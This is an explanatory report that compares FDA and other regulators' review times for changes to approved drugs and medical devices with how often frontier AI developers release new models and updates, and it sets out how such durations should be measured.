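# Regulatory review times in other industries compared with frontier AI release intervals

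## What is being compared and how to time it

Makers of medicines, medical devices and aircraft, and operators of nuclear plants, need a regulator's approval for many changes to a product or plant that has already been approved. These reviews take from weeks to years. The leading developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, release a new model or an update every few weeks, and in most cases no authority has to approve it first. People who argue for or against outside review of AI models before release eventually compare these review times with AI release intervals.

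The comparison needs two numbers, review time and release interval, both measured in calendar days. Review time runs from the filing of a complete application to the decision or, for an AI model, from the day an outside reviewer first gets access to the model to the day of the reviewer's report. The release interval is the time between one release and the next. Dividing review time by release interval gives releases per review, the average number of reviews that would be open at once if every release got one. A 180-day review and a 30-day interval give six releases per review. Both inputs can change severalfold depending on what one counts, so the definitions have to be settled first.

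### What an AI developer releases

OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* for 2026 list both new models and model updates, which are changes to a released model or its settings that the developer does not launch as a new model. On July 9, OpenAI began rolling out a new flagship reasoning model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Two earlier entries were updates. On January 22, OpenAI made GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational by changing its system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before every conversation. On May 28, it adjusted GPT-5.5 Instant to make answers easier to read and less crowded with bullet points.

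Some updates are accidental, so a company could not have applied for approval before making them. On January 10, OpenAI reduced how long GPT-5.2 Thinking reasons before answering at the two faster settings, and unintentionally did the same at the "Extended" setting. It restored the "Extended" setting on February 4, 25 days later.

Developers also release products that run on existing models. An entry of November 13, 2026 in OpenAI's *Mga note ng pag-release*, the Filipino-language edition of its product release notes, introduces ChatGPT Wallet, which lets the assistant pay for a purchase after the user checks the details and authorizes it. A release like this can expand what a model is able to do without changing the model.

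A release's name is a poor guide to which of these it is. OpenAI launched o3-pro under its own name in June 2025, but it uses the same underlying model as the earlier o3, and the company pointed readers to o3's safety documentation. The log has two entries from March 2026, thirteen days apart, that are both headed as updates to GPT-5.3 Instant. The first introduced the new version number, and the second adjusted the tone of follow-ups.

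Lawmakers also draw the line between one model and the next in different places. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which interpret the EU's AI Act but do not bind developers, give each model a "lifecycle". According to the law firm Orrick's summary, *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), anything the original developer later does with a large pre-training run (the first and broadest stage of training) belongs to the same lifecycle and never makes a new model. Other companies that modify the model take on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Two releases with different names could therefore count as one model under the guidelines if the same developer built them from the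 same pre-training run.

California's 2025 law on frontier AI requires a public report for each new frontier model and for each "substantially modified version" of an existing one (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). Large developers describe in their own published frameworks how they decide which modifications are substantial, so two developers could make the same change and only one would have to publish a report.

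### First approvals and change approvals

Regulators of physical products distinguish more sharply between first approvals and approvals of changes. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) calls a first application for a high-risk medical device an original premarket approval application, or PMA. To change an approved device, the company files a supplement. Nuclear regulators call the equivalent of a supplement an amendment.

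In its review commitments for fiscal years 2023 to 2027, the FDA defined types of device supplement that differ by the size of the change. A panel-track supplement covers a significant change in design or performance, or a new medical use, where the FDA needs substantial clinical data to judge it. A 180-day supplement covers a significant change to aspects such as components, materials, software or labeling. A real-time supplement covers a minor change, which the agency and the company go through together in a meeting.

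Most AI releases resemble supplements, the applications companies file to change an approved product. A developer that adjusts a model's tone, alters its system prompt or trains it further starts from a product already in use, which the developer and any outside reviewer already know a good deal about. Comparing such a release with the years a wholly new drug takes makes regulators look slower than they are at reviewing changes. The fair comparison for the typical AI release is with the approval of a change, often a minor one.

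However, a model from a new pre-training run, or one with abilities its predecessor lacked, is closer to a panel-track supplement or even a first approval. AI updates are also more likely than a new tablet coating to have unintended effects. In June 2025 OpenAI rolled back a version of its o4-mini model less than a week after deploying it. The company had meant to improve the length of the model's responses, but its automated monitoring detected a rise in content flags. This is a reason to be careful about classifying AI updates by what the developer meant to change.

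### How regulators treat a change

Regulators do not examine every change in advance. One section of the federal code, eCFR's *Supplements and other changes to an approved NDA* (new drug application), sets out the main ways US drug law treats changes.

Under prior approval, a maker may not use a change, or sell a product that includes it, until the regulator agrees. Changing a pill's formula, including its inactive ingredients, normally requires prior approval.

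Under notify and proceed, the maker tells the regulator and may go ahead at once or after a short wait, unless the regulator objects. A company that strengthens a warning in the body of a drug's label may ship the relabeled product as soon as the FDA receives the notice. Certain packaging changes require a 30-day wait, during which the FDA can reply that information is missing or that the change needs prior approval. If the agency later disapproves a manufacturing change, it may order the company to stop distributing the drug made that way.

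A record-only change is one that the maker assesses and documents itself, subject to later inspection, such as stamping a different code on an ordinary tablet. The drug maker describes the change in its next annual report, with its date, any test data, and a statement that the company assessed the effects.

The treatment depends on a change's potential for harm ("substantial", "moderate" or "minimal" potential for an adverse effect, in the code's terms), and the direction of the change matters as well as its size. A company can strengthen a warning immediately, but softening the same warning would fall under the general rule for labels, which requires prior approval.

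Under notify and proceed, a review can last longer than the delay it causes. The FDA may take months to finish reviewing a supplement whose product has been on sale since day 30, or since day one. An average review time that mixes such supplements with prior approvals therefore overstates how long companies wait. California's AI law requires no wait, because the developer publishes its report before or at release and does not need an official's approval.

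### Choices in timing a review

The clock on a regulatory review does not always start when a company first submits its application. Many medical devices reach the US market through a 510(k), a notification that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Under guidance from the FDA (2022), the agency checks within 15 calendar days whether a 510(k) is complete. If it is, the clock runs from the day of receipt; otherwise it starts when the missing parts arrive.

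The review clock stops when the FDA formally asks for additional information, and the company has up to 180 calendar days to reply. If the reply is incomplete, the agency puts the application back on hold as of the date of its original request, so the clock does not restart.

Agency days are those on which an application is with the regulator rather than the applicant. The FDA calls them "FDA Days", and other regulators count them in similar ways. Calendar days also include the time the application is with the applicant. FDAnews' *FDA Details Time Clock Strategies for PMAs, 510(k)s in Draft Guidance* reports that the FDA's goals for device reviews excluded that time until 2012, when a new agreement set some of them in total calendar days for the first time. Agency days are a fair measure of how hard the regulator is working, but release intervals should be compared with calendar days, because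 those measure how long a product's maker, or an AI developer, would have to wait.

Review targets can differ from achieved review times. The FDA aims to decide 95 percent of 510(k)s within 90 agency days, and has a separate goal of 112 calendar days for the average total time in fiscal year 2025. Writers who give "90 days" as the length of a 510(k) review are quoting the first goal, which excludes the applicant's time and doesn't cover the slowest 5 percent of reviews.

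A few slow reviews can raise the average well above the typical wait. If five reviews take 50, 60, 70, 80 and 340 days, the mean is 120 days and the median is 70, and four of the five applicants waited far less than the mean. To limit this effect, the FDA drops the highest and lowest 2 percent of values before averaging 510(k) review times for fiscal years 2024 to 2027. For 2023, it dropped every application with a single hold longer than 180 days and then the slowest 5 percent of the rest. Part of any difference between the 2023 and 2024 averages may come from this change in method. The agency also waits until 99 percent of a year's 510(k)s have a decision before it treats the year as closed. This is sensible because an average of only the applications decided so far leaves out slow ones still pending and is therefore too short.

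The FDA counts withdrawn applications differently in its review times for first approvals and for changes, which can distort comparisons between them. For an original PMA, both withdrawals and denials count as decisions. For a 510(k), only a finding that the device is or is not substantially equivalent counts, and withdrawals don't count for 180-day and real-time supplements either. If companies tend to withdraw difficult applications after long exchanges, the published times for those routes will be shorter than the times applicants as a group experienced.

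### One application at 90, 140 and 200 days

Accurate figures for the same review can differ widely, as a hypothetical case shows. A company applies for approval of a change, but its application is incomplete, and the agency receives the complete version 60 days later. Reviewers work on it for 50 days, then ask for more information. The company takes 50 days to answer. Reviewers need 40 more days and then approve the change.

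| Stage | Agency days | Calendar days from complete filing | Calendar days from first submission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company completes the application | – | – | 60 |
| First round of review | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Company answers questions | – | 50 | 50 |
| Second round of review | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Total | 90 | 140 | 200 |

The agency can report 90 days and, under a goal like the one for 510(k)s, call the review on time. The company can complain of 200 days. Review time, as defined at the start, is 140 days. If an AI developer has a release every 30 days, the same application gives 3 releases per review by the agency's count, 4.7 by review time and 6.7 by the company's count. A writer can therefore more than double the result by choosing a different count, without misstating anything.

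### Time spent before filing

None of the three figures includes the time spent gathering evidence. A drug company's prior approval supplement must describe the studies it ran to assess the change and include their data, so the testing is finished before any review clock starts. For a panel-track device supplement, that testing has to produce clinical data. The figures also leave out some of the FDA's own work, since companies can ask it for written feedback on their plans before they file.

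Pre-filing time belongs in its own column because the two industries divide the work differently. FDA reviewers mostly examine evidence that the company has already produced. Outside evaluators of an AI model usually run tests themselves, so much of the evidence-gathering happens during their access window, the time they have with the model before release. Including years of clinical trials in the regulator's total while leaving months of in-house testing out of the developer's exaggerates the gap between the industries.

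The FDA does measure the two periods separately in one program. For certain novel devices, it tracks the time from "Breakthrough" designation to the marketing application and the time from application to authorization. Its draft commitments for the period that begins with fiscal year 2028 keep the two measures separate.

In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) propose that AI laboratories publish two durations for each generation of model: the time from the start of training to readiness for release, and the time an independent team with full access takes to complete a predefined review. They expect laboratories to game both numbers, for instance by starting the first clock late, so they want an outside supervisor to keep the clocks and publish any change in the counting rules. They also warn that neither number establishes safety, because the length of a review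 doesn't determine its quality. This is also true of review times in medicine, aviation and nuclear power.

Build time should not be used in place of the release interval, because a developer can build several models at once. A developer that spends nine months on each model but starts a new one every two months also releases one every two months. A 90-day review would take a third of the build time, but the next review would start before it ended.

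### What to collect before starting

For each regulator, a reader needs:

- the type of application, and whether it is a first approval or a change, under prior approval or notify and proceed;
- the events that start and stop the clock;
- agency days and applicant days as separate figures;
- the achieved time, with any target kept apart from it;
- a median or some measure of spread, and the rule for trimming if there is only a mean;
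- the filing year, and the share of that year's applications that have a decision;
- the numbers withdrawn and refused;
- the time before filing, where anyone has recorded it.

The FDA's device program currently publishes most of this, including quintiles (the values that split applications into five equal groups) for FDA, industry and total days. Its draft for 2028 onward keeps the averages but omits the quintiles, which would make it harder to tell whether an average reflects a typical review or is skewed.

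For each AI developer, a reader needs a dated list of releases that separates new models, model updates and products, and a stated rule for which of them count. The reader also needs to know when outside evaluators got access, when they delivered their findings, and whether they tested the version the public received. Release dates are easy to find, but access dates are much harder. California's law requires large developers to publish the release date and summarize the extent of third-party evaluators' involvement, but not to disclose when those evaluators started or how long they had.

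## Timing FDA review of medical device changes

A medical device's route to the US market depends mainly on its risk and on whether a similar device is already on sale. The most common route is the 510(k), for devices substantially equivalent to an existing one. For a moderate-risk device with no equivalent, the company can file a De Novo request, which asks the FDA to create a new device category with its own safety requirements. High-risk devices such as pacemakers need premarket approval (PMA), for which companies submit clinical data on safety and effectiveness.

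Device changes go through the same review routes as new devices or shorter ones. A significant change to a 510(k) device needs a new 510(k), though a company modifying its own device can often use the shorter Special 510(k), which the FDA aims to review in 30 days. Panel-track, 180-day and real-time PMA supplements need approval before the company can sell the changed device. A 30-day notice covers changes to manufacturing methods, which the company may make after 30 days unless the FDA finds the notice inadequate. The FDA can then convert the notice into a supplement with a 135-day review. A "special" supplement covers changes that make a device safer, such as a stronger warning, and the company may make these before the FDA approves them.

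### Targets and achieved times

Device companies pay the FDA user fees, and in return the agency commits to review targets. The current agreement, the fifth under the Medical Device User Fee Amendments (MDUFA), covers fiscal years 2023 to 2027. A fiscal year starts in October, and the FDA groups applications by the year it received them. The figures below come from the FDA's *Agenda for Quarterly Meeting on MDUFA V (FY 2023-2027) Performance* (2026), which covers decisions through June 30, 2026.

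| Route | Target for FY 2025 | Share on time, FY 2025 | Average calendar days, FY 2024 | Average calendar days, FY 2025 so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) | 95% within 90 agency days | 97.9% | 144 | 141 |
| De Novo | 70% within 150 agency days | 92.0% | 248 | 278 |
| Original PMA or panel-track supplement, no advisory committee | 90% within 180 agency days | 97.3% | 320 | 240 |
| Original PMA or panel-track supplement, with advisory committee | 90% within 320 agency days | no filings | 502 (two decisions) | – |
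| 180-day supplement | 95% within 180 agency days | 97.7% | not given | not given |
| Real-time supplement | 95% within 90 agency days | 99.6% | not given | not given |
| 30-day notice | none; the company may proceed after 30 days | not given | not given | not given |

The last column is provisional. The FDA had yet to decide 13 of the 86 PMAs and panel-track supplements from fiscal year 2025 that were reviewed without an advisory committee of outside experts. The 240-day figure will rise because the slowest applications finish last. The 2024 figure of 320 days is the better one to quote, since it rests on 63 decisions out of 64. But the 2024 figure doesn't isolate device changes, because the FDA reports original PMAs and panel-track supplements together. Despite the name, few panel-track supplements go before an advisory panel. Of the 67 applications in the combined 2024 group, three did.

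The FDA publishes the share of 180-day and real-time supplements it reviews on time, but not their average review time. Real-time reviews probably involve little waiting for the company, since the five that have missed the target since fiscal year 2023 all had zero applicant days. Ninety calendar days is therefore a reasonable upper estimate for a minor device change. Using 180 calendar days as the estimate for 180-day supplements would be risky, because the six late ones from those years spent an average of about two and a half months with the applicants, on top of more than 180 days with the FDA.

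Under the definitions in the FDA's *Performance Report to Congress* for fiscal year 2025, the clock for a PMA or supplement also stops when the agency sends a "not approvable" letter, which tells the company what is wrong. The agency sent such letters for 8 of the 63 decided PMAs and panel-track supplements in the 2024 group, and for 15 of 179 decided 180-day supplements. A company that fixes the problem and later wins approval has waited longer than the published review time.

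Decisions on De Novo requests include withdrawals and cases where the FDA closes the file because the company never answered its questions. Only 29 of the 72 decisions in the 2024 group granted the request, so most of the requests in the 248-day average failed.

### The 510(k) at 90, 112 and 156 days

People quote at least three numbers for the length of a 510(k) review, and they measure different things. The FDA met its 90-day target on 3,331 of 3,377 decisions for fiscal year 2025, but about two in five decisions took between 85 and 90 agency days.

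The FDA also aims to send its first substantive response, usually a list of problems or word that there are none, within 60 days. If that response is a formal request for more information, the review clock stops with about 30 of the FDA's 90 days left. A company that takes the full 180 days it is allowed to reply can therefore wait 270 calendar days for a decision that still meets the 90-day target.

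The average 510(k) in the 2025 group spent 76 days with the FDA and 66 with the applicant, for a total of 141 (the figures are rounded). The FDA decided a fifth of the applications within 60 calendar days, while the slowest fifth took at least 237. The median was between 102 and 153 days. These figures exclude the 392 accepted applications that ended without a ruling on equivalence, nearly all because the company withdrew the application or the FDA closed the file.

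The second number people quote, 112 days, is a goal for the average total time, which the FDA and applicants share responsibility for meeting. The user-fee agreement set the goal at 128 calendar days for fiscal year 2023, 124 for 2024 and 112 for 2025, while the 90-day target did not change. If the agency keeps averaging 76 days, companies would have 36 days to meet the 112-day goal, a little over half of what they now take. Meeting it depends on companies replying faster or reviewers finishing well before their own deadline, and neither has happened.

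The FDA met its 2023 goal by one day, at 127 days, and missed its 2024 goal by 15 days, at 139. The miss mostly reflects how long 510(k)s were already taking, since the quarterly report's untrimmed averages were 141.5 days for 2023 and 143.6 for 2024. Most of the 12-day rise in the official figure seems to come from the change in trimming rules described earlier, because the 2023 rule dropped more of the slow reviews. The untrimmed averages leave out a second FDA center and reviews by accredited outside firms in both years.

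Staff cuts probably did not cause that miss. MedTech Dive (2026), a trade news site, reports that the FDA cut more than 3,000 roles in 2025, but companies filed the 2024 group between October 2023 and September 2024, and the agency had decided most of it before the cuts could have an effect. The cuts could affect later years. The 2025 group was still too incomplete for an official total in the report to Congress, but its untrimmed average was 141 days against a goal of 112, so a miss is close to certain.

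None of this appears in the FDA's *CDRH Annual Report 2025*, the yearly summary from its device center. The report marks every review goal it lists as "on track", but it lists only the goals for first responses, decisions in agency days and advice before filing, not those for total time. MedTech Dive reports that the draft agreement for 2028 to 2032 starts the 510(k) goal at 128 days and lowers it to 112 over the five years, so the FDA and the industry are in effect planning to attempt the same reduction again.

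The figure of about 156 days comes from the investment bank BTIG's analysis of FDA data on the 1,669 devices cleared in the first half of 2026. BTIG grouped devices by clearance date, so its average includes long-pending applications from earlier years. The FDA groups them by the date it received the application, and its average for fiscal year 2026 was only 87 days at the end of June because 1,450 of the 2,454 accepted applications were still undecided. Both averages cover 510(k)s decided in roughly the same months, but the FDA's is nearly useless as a forecast.

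BTIG may also have counted from an earlier date. The FDA starts counting when it has a complete application, and 7 percent of 510(k)s in the 2025 group failed the first completeness check. If BTIG counted from first submission, its average would include the time those companies spent fixing their applications. Some of the difference may be a real slowdown, since BTIG found that the average had risen by seven or eight days in a year. For a typical 510(k), 141 days is the safer figure, but BTIG's 156 is a reason to expect the next average to be higher.

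BTIG's average time to approval for original PMAs was nearly 599 days, up from about 402 a year earlier. The average covered only 23 approvals, and a few outliers raised it. It would also include the full wait of any company that first received a "not approvable" letter.

When companies ask for written feedback before filing, the FDA tries to give it within 70 calendar days. It received about 4,500 such requests in fiscal year 2025, more than it received 510(k)s. The draft agreement adds a 45-day goal for follow-up questions.

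### How far changes outnumber first approvals

In 2025 the FDA authorized 41 original PMAs and 2,210 PMA supplements, about 54 changes for every new high-risk device. It also authorized 3,238 510(k)s and 27 De Novos. These counts come from a database search in *U.S. FDA Issues 2025 Annual Report on Medical Device Regulatory Activities* by Fitzgerald (2026), a consultant at the regulatory advisory firm Emergo by UL. They include only successful applications and don't separate 510(k)s for new devices from those for changes.

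Most supplements get a light review. The FDA received 208 supplements of the 180-day type and 274 of the real-time type in fiscal year 2025. The total of 2,210 covers a different twelve-month period, but roughly 1,700 of those supplements must have been 30-day notices or other quick filings. *Risk of Recall Associated With Modifications to High-risk Medical Devices* (2023) reports 10,776 supplements for the 373 original devices the FDA approved from 2008 to 2019, about 29 each. Two-thirds were 30-day notices or the 135-day supplements that can follow from them, 17 percent were 180-day supplements, and 11 percent were real-time supplements. Only 132, about 1 in 82, were panel-track.

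The heart device with the most supplements had 307. The study came out in 2023, so that device can't have been on sale for much more than 15 years, and its maker changed it at least once every 18 days or so on average. One PMA can cover a family of related models, so no single model changed that often. Even so, the FDA has handled changes to a high-risk product that came about as often as AI developers release updates, and it did so by examining few of them closely.

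The best-known study of this pattern is *FDA Approval of Cardiac Implantable Electronic Devices* by Rome, Kramer and Kesselheim, published in JAMA in 2014. The researchers searched the FDA's PMA database for every pacemaker, implantable defibrillator and related device approved from 1979 to 2012, according to the American College of Cardiology's description under the same title (2014). They recorded each supplement's approval date, its type and the nature of the change, then counted supplements per original PMA and tracked the trends over time.

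The study of cardiac devices found 77 original approvals and 5,829 supplements. More than a third of the supplements changed a device's design or materials, and in most of those cases the FDA didn't require new clinical data, according to Harvard Medical School's *New study by HMS student evaluates FDA approval of cardiac devices*. The school's article gives an "average of 50" supplements per device. This is probably the median, because the mean is about 76 (5,829 divided by 77), and a few devices with very long histories would pull the mean up.

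The worry is that a company can change a device dozens of times, each time with a modest comparison to the previous version, until the device on sale has little in common with the one that went through clinical trials. Most of the heart devices in use when the study came out had reached patients as supplements. However, the study counted approvals and did not measure harm, so it doesn't show whether the lighter reviews let through worse devices. A full PMA for every change would also have delayed improvements, including safer designs.

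### When a software change needs a new 510(k)

The counts above leave out every change that a company decides it need not send to the FDA. Under federal rules, a company must file a new 510(k) if a change could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness, or if it substantially alters the intended use. If the company itself concludes that a change meets neither condition, it writes down its reasoning and keeps the document, known in the industry as a note to file or letter to file. Such a record-only change takes no review time, and the FDA normally sees the note only if an inspector asks for it.

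The FDA's 2017 guidance on software changes turns this rule into a series of questions. A change needs only a note to file if it is made solely to strengthen cybersecurity, with no other effect on the device, or if it only returns the device to the specifications the FDA last cleared. A new 510(k) is likely necessary if the change creates or alters a risk of significant harm that the cleared version doesn't already control, requires a new safeguard against such harm, or could significantly affect clinical functions or performance closely tied to the intended use. Otherwise, a note to file is usually enough.

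A hospital infusion pump uses software to control the delivery of drugs into a patient's vein. The maker could patch a security hole in that software, or fix a bug that made the pump depart from its cleared specifications, and only document the change. If it changed how the pump detects a blocked line, it would probably have to submit the change to the FDA for review, because a mistake could leave a patient without a drug.

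Companies must compare the new version of a device with the one the FDA last cleared, not just the one they last shipped. Otherwise a company could make a large change in twenty small steps and never file for review. If routine testing turns up something unexpected, the company has to reconsider whether to file. If it doesn't file, the FDA can disagree with that decision at an inspection and conclude that the company has been selling an uncleared device.

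Software that uses machine learning fits badly into this scheme. A company usually retrains a diagnostic model to change its performance, and that sort of change calls for a new 510(k). If the company retrained the model every three months and each 510(k) took 141 days, it would have about one and a half reviews open on average and would often finish a new version before the FDA had decided on the last.

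### Predetermined change control plans

In 2022 Congress allowed device makers to submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes future changes to a device and how the company will test them. If the FDA authorizes the plan along with the device, the company can make those changes without a new filing. The law covers all kinds of devices, but the plans are especially useful for AI-enabled ones, of which the FDA had authorized more than 1,300 by the end of 2025. Under FDA guidance, a plan for an AI-enabled device should include a description of the planned changes, a protocol for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks.

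In an invented example, a program marks possible bleeding on brain scans of adults so that a radiologist looks at those scans first. The version in the company's 510(k) detects 90 percent of bleeds and correctly leaves unmarked 88 percent of scans without bleeding.

**What the FDA approves in advance.** The company lists two planned changes: retraining on more scans to catch more bleeds, and supporting scanners from two more manufacturers. It states in the protocol where the new scans will come from, and sets aside test scans from hospitals that supplied no training data. It commits to releasing an update only if the program does at least as well as the cleared version on both measures, overall and for each make of scanner. It also explains how it will tell users about updates and respond if performance drops in practice. The assessment covers how each change could go wrong and how the two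 could interact. FDA reviewers examine all this as part of the 510(k) and can ask for tighter limits before clearing the device.

Six months later, a retrained version catches 93 percent of bleeds and correctly passes 89 percent of scans without bleeds, and it performs no worse than before on any make of scanner. The company releases it without a new filing, updates the user instructions and keeps the test records for inspectors. The next version catches 95 percent of bleeds but correctly passes only 84 percent of scans without them. Catching more bleeds might be worth the extra false alarms, but the company promised not to trade one for the other, so it can't release this version under the plan. It can keep training or submit this version to the FDA in a new 510(k).

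The company can't use the plan to add detection of skull fractures, to cover children, or to let the program clear scans that no radiologist will read, because the plan didn't describe these changes and they alter what the device is for. For a smaller unlisted change, the company goes back to the ordinary questions and may need only a note to file. Loosening the plan's test limits would generally need a new submission, since otherwise a company could rewrite the conditions the FDA had agreed to.

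A plan moves review earlier but doesn't eliminate it. The user-fee targets set no separate deadline for plans, so the usual 510(k) target of 90 agency days applies, and the quarterly figures don't show whether applications with plans take longer. After one wait of perhaps 141 days, the company can release every later update that passes the tests. The law also limits drift between products by requiring a competitor that claims substantial equivalence to compare its device with the version the FDA originally authorized, not one updated under the plan.

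The arrangement suits the brain-scan program because the company can define good performance in advance and measure it on a fixed set of scans. Doing this for a general-purpose AI model would be much harder. Even for a medical device, the plan works only for changes the company foresaw when it filed.

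## Timing FDA review of drug changes

Drug companies often change approved products, mostly in how they make them. In fiscal year 2025, the FDA received 3,454 supplements for manufacturing changes to prescription drugs and biological medicines, compared with 157 original applications, according to the FDA's drug user-fee report for that year. The supplement total excludes label-only supplements and the minor changes that companies list once a year.

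21 CFR 314.70 sorts changes to ordinary drugs into four categories. The company decides which category a change belongs to, and the category determines how long the company has to wait. The FDA (2004) issued the current version of the rule to carry out a section of the federal drug law, almost five years after proposing it.

| FDA category | When the company may ship | Manufacturing example | Labeling example |
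|---|---|---|---|
| Prior approval supplement | After the FDA approves the change | A new way of sterilizing an injectable drug | Rewriting the Medication Guide, a leaflet for patients |
| "Changes being effected in 30 days" supplement | 30 days after the FDA receives the supplement, unless it objects | Dropping a quality test to match a change in the official drug standards | None |
| "Changes being effected" supplement | As soon as the FDA receives the supplement | Adding a quality test | Adding a condition that rules out using the drug |
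| Annual report | At once, after the company's own assessment | Replacing a machine with another of the same design | Correcting a typing error |

The FDA puts adding a quality test and dropping one in different categories because only dropping a test could let a bad batch through. Dropping a test generally needs prior approval if the official standards haven't changed.

A company can also get a manufacturing change into a lighter reporting category by agreeing on the tests with the FDA in advance. It submits a protocol for one type of change, listing the studies it will run and the results it must achieve, and the FDA reviews this as a prior approval supplement. After approving the protocol, the FDA may accept later changes of that type with a shorter wait or none, according to the eCFR text of the rule. This resembles the predetermined change control plans for devices, except that the drug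 company still reports each change in whichever category then applies.

### Targets and results

Drug companies, like device makers, pay user fees, and the FDA commits to act on 90 percent of each type of application within a set time. A company typically files an efficacy supplement to get a drug approved for a new use, such as treating a second type of cancer. The FDA applies the shorter "priority" target if the drug would be a significant improvement on existing treatments or if no satisfactory treatment exists.

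| Supplement | Target for 90% | On time, FY 2024 | On time, FY 2025 so far | FY 2025 still pending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing, prior approval required | 4 months | 1,363 of 1,411 (97%) | 1,003 of 1,045 (96%) | 622 |
| Manufacturing, prior approval not required | 6 months | 1,759 of 1,796 (98%) | 1,049 of 1,065 (98%) | 722 |
| Efficacy, priority | 6 months | 86 of 90 (96%) | 39 of 39 (100%) | 47 |
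| Efficacy, standard | 10 months | 197 of 207 (95%) | 51 of 53 (96%) | 132 |

The figures come from the FDA's drug user-fee report, which counts decisions through September 30, 2025. The 2024 column is final, so it is safer to quote. "Pending" covers supplements that had not yet reached their deadline.

A company can sell a drug with a moderate manufacturing change while the FDA reviews the change, so the six-month review target doesn't measure delay. Using six months as the wait overstates it at least sixfold.

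These targets run in calendar months from the day the FDA receives the supplement, so they are closer to total review time than the 90 agency days for a 510(k). But the FDA can move a goal date back when a company sends substantial new data during the review, and a refusal issued by the goal date still counts as on time. The FDA usually refuses with a "complete response" letter, which, like the "not approvable" letter for devices, leaves the company waiting beyond the target.

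The report gives median approval times for new drugs but not for supplements, so it doesn't show whether a major manufacturing change typically takes two months or nearly four. Four months is therefore a reasonable planning figure. The report also omits labeling supplements, which have no user-fee target, so a company that wants to soften a warning can't look up how long approval usually takes.

The FDA received a third more prior approval manufacturing supplements in fiscal year 2025 than it averaged over the previous five years, but the share it reviewed on time has barely changed so far. The agency and the industry seem content with the review targets, since their proposal for 2028 to 2032 leaves the goals for new drugs and manufacturing supplements unchanged, according to *PDUFA VIII* (Eglovitch, 2026), an article in a regulatory trade publication.

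### Moving production to a new plant

Changes of manufacturing site are among the more common requests that companies make after approval, according to FDA officials quoted in RAPS's *FDA officials address common pitfalls affecting post-approval change applications*. (They were discussing generic drugs, but makers of brand-name drugs move production too.)

Suppose a company wants to move production of its ordinary blood-pressure tablet to a contractor. The rule requires it to first have the contractor make trial batches and compare their strength, purity and speed of dissolving with those of tablets from the old plant. This work could take months before the review period begins.

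The company then has to choose a category. The rule covers changes in "facilities" but doesn't list site moves among its examples, so the company turns to FDA's *Changes to an Approved NDA or ANDA*, a guidance document with attachments on manufacturing sites and on inspections by type of operation. If the FDA has never inspected the new plant for making tablets, the move needs prior approval, and the company should plan for four months. If the plant has a good record, the company can usually file a 30-day supplement for an ordinary tablet. Moving only the step in which workers put sealed bottles into cartons has little potential to harm the drug, so the company could probably wait to report it in the annual report.

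In this case the plant has a good record, and the FDA receives a 30-day supplement on March 1. If the agency raises no objection by March 31, the company may start shipping tablets from the new plant, although the FDA hasn't yet approved the change. The reviewers' six-month target for a decision is September 1. If they reject the change on August 20, the agency may order the company to stop distributing those tablets, which it will have been shipping for almost five months.

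The rule gives the FDA two grounds for stopping the company during the 30 days, and the delay depends on which one it uses:

- **Missing information.** On March 20 the FDA tells the company that it left out some test data. The company can't ship until it supplies them. It does so on April 10, and may start shipping that day, 40 days after the FDA first received the supplement, because the rule sets no second 30-day wait.
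- **Wrong category.** On March 25 the FDA tells the company that the move needs prior approval. The company now has to wait for a decision. If the four-month target runs from the original filing, that decision is due by July 1, three months after the company had planned to start.

In both cases the company can keep selling tablets from the old plant while that plant stays open. A company that has lost its old plant, for instance in a fire, can ask the FDA to expedite a prior approval supplement for public health reasons or because delay would cause extraordinary hardship.

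### Approvals just before a deadline

A review deadline gives companies a date they can plan around, but it might also push reviewers into hasty decisions. The best-known evidence concerns new drugs, not supplements. *Drug Review Deadlines and Subsequent Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, New England Journal of Medicine, 2008) found that drugs the FDA approved just before a user-fee deadline had more safety problems after approval than drugs it approved at other times.

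The FDA replied that it could not reproduce the numbers. Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed* reports that Douglas Throckmorton, an official at the agency's drug center, also said that the FDA approves the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline. If so, the comparison group would be small and unusual, consisting of drugs that reviewers found easy enough to approve early and drugs with enough problems to miss the deadline.

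In *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2011) first examined whether deadlines had changed the timing of approvals, with a longer run of data than Carpenter had used before. For 1,034 drugs with new active ingredients, approved between 1950 and 2008, they estimated how likely the FDA was to approve a drug in each month of its review if it hadn't done so already.

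For priority drugs under the six-month deadline, approval was about eight times as likely in month six as in month four, and the rate fell nearly twelvefold by month eight. Before Congress introduced deadlines in 1992, the rate had been lower in month six than in month four or month eight. For standard drugs, approvals clustered in month twelve while the deadline was twelve months. After 1997, the deadline dropped to ten months and the rate in month ten rose. This shift is hard to explain by anything other than the deadline. Decisions on 510(k)s for medical devices also cluster before their 90-day target.

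The same paper also examined the safety records of 337 drugs submitted between 1993 and 2006, comparing those approved in the last two months before the deadline with all the others. It adjusted for the disease treated, the year, the drug's priority status, the number of earlier drugs for the same disease and the company's experience with approvals. The odds of a new black-box warning, the most serious kind on a US drug label, were 3.27 times as high for the deadline group, and the odds of a withdrawal for safety reasons were 6.92 times as high. Safety alerts were also more common. Companies were somewhat more likely to discontinue a dosage form of a drug in the deadline group, but that difference was not statistically significant.

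The paper describes its first two odds ratios, 3.27 and 6.92, as if they were ratios of probabilities, which overstates the differences somewhat. If 10 percent of the other drugs had received a new black-box warning, an odds ratio of 3.27 would mean that about 27 percent of the deadline group had, or 2.7 times the share. The two ratios are closer for rarer events such as withdrawals.

Carpenter and colleagues hypothesize that deadlines rush the end of a review, when FDA staff settle the wording of the label and consult outside advisers. In a 2003 survey by the health department's inspector general, FDA staff complained of a rush to finalize labels. Drugs reviewed under deadlines were also less likely to go before an advisory committee than drugs from before 1992. But the evidence that the FDA skipped committees more often for drugs approved close to the deadline was weaker, and was statistically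 significant in only one of two models.

Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli, a critic of the 2008 paper, disputed the safety result in *Time Enough for Safety*. They reported several clear errors in the 2011 data and obvious confounding variables missing from the analysis. After correcting the data and adding such variables, they found that the link between deadlines and safety problems was neither robust nor statistically significant.

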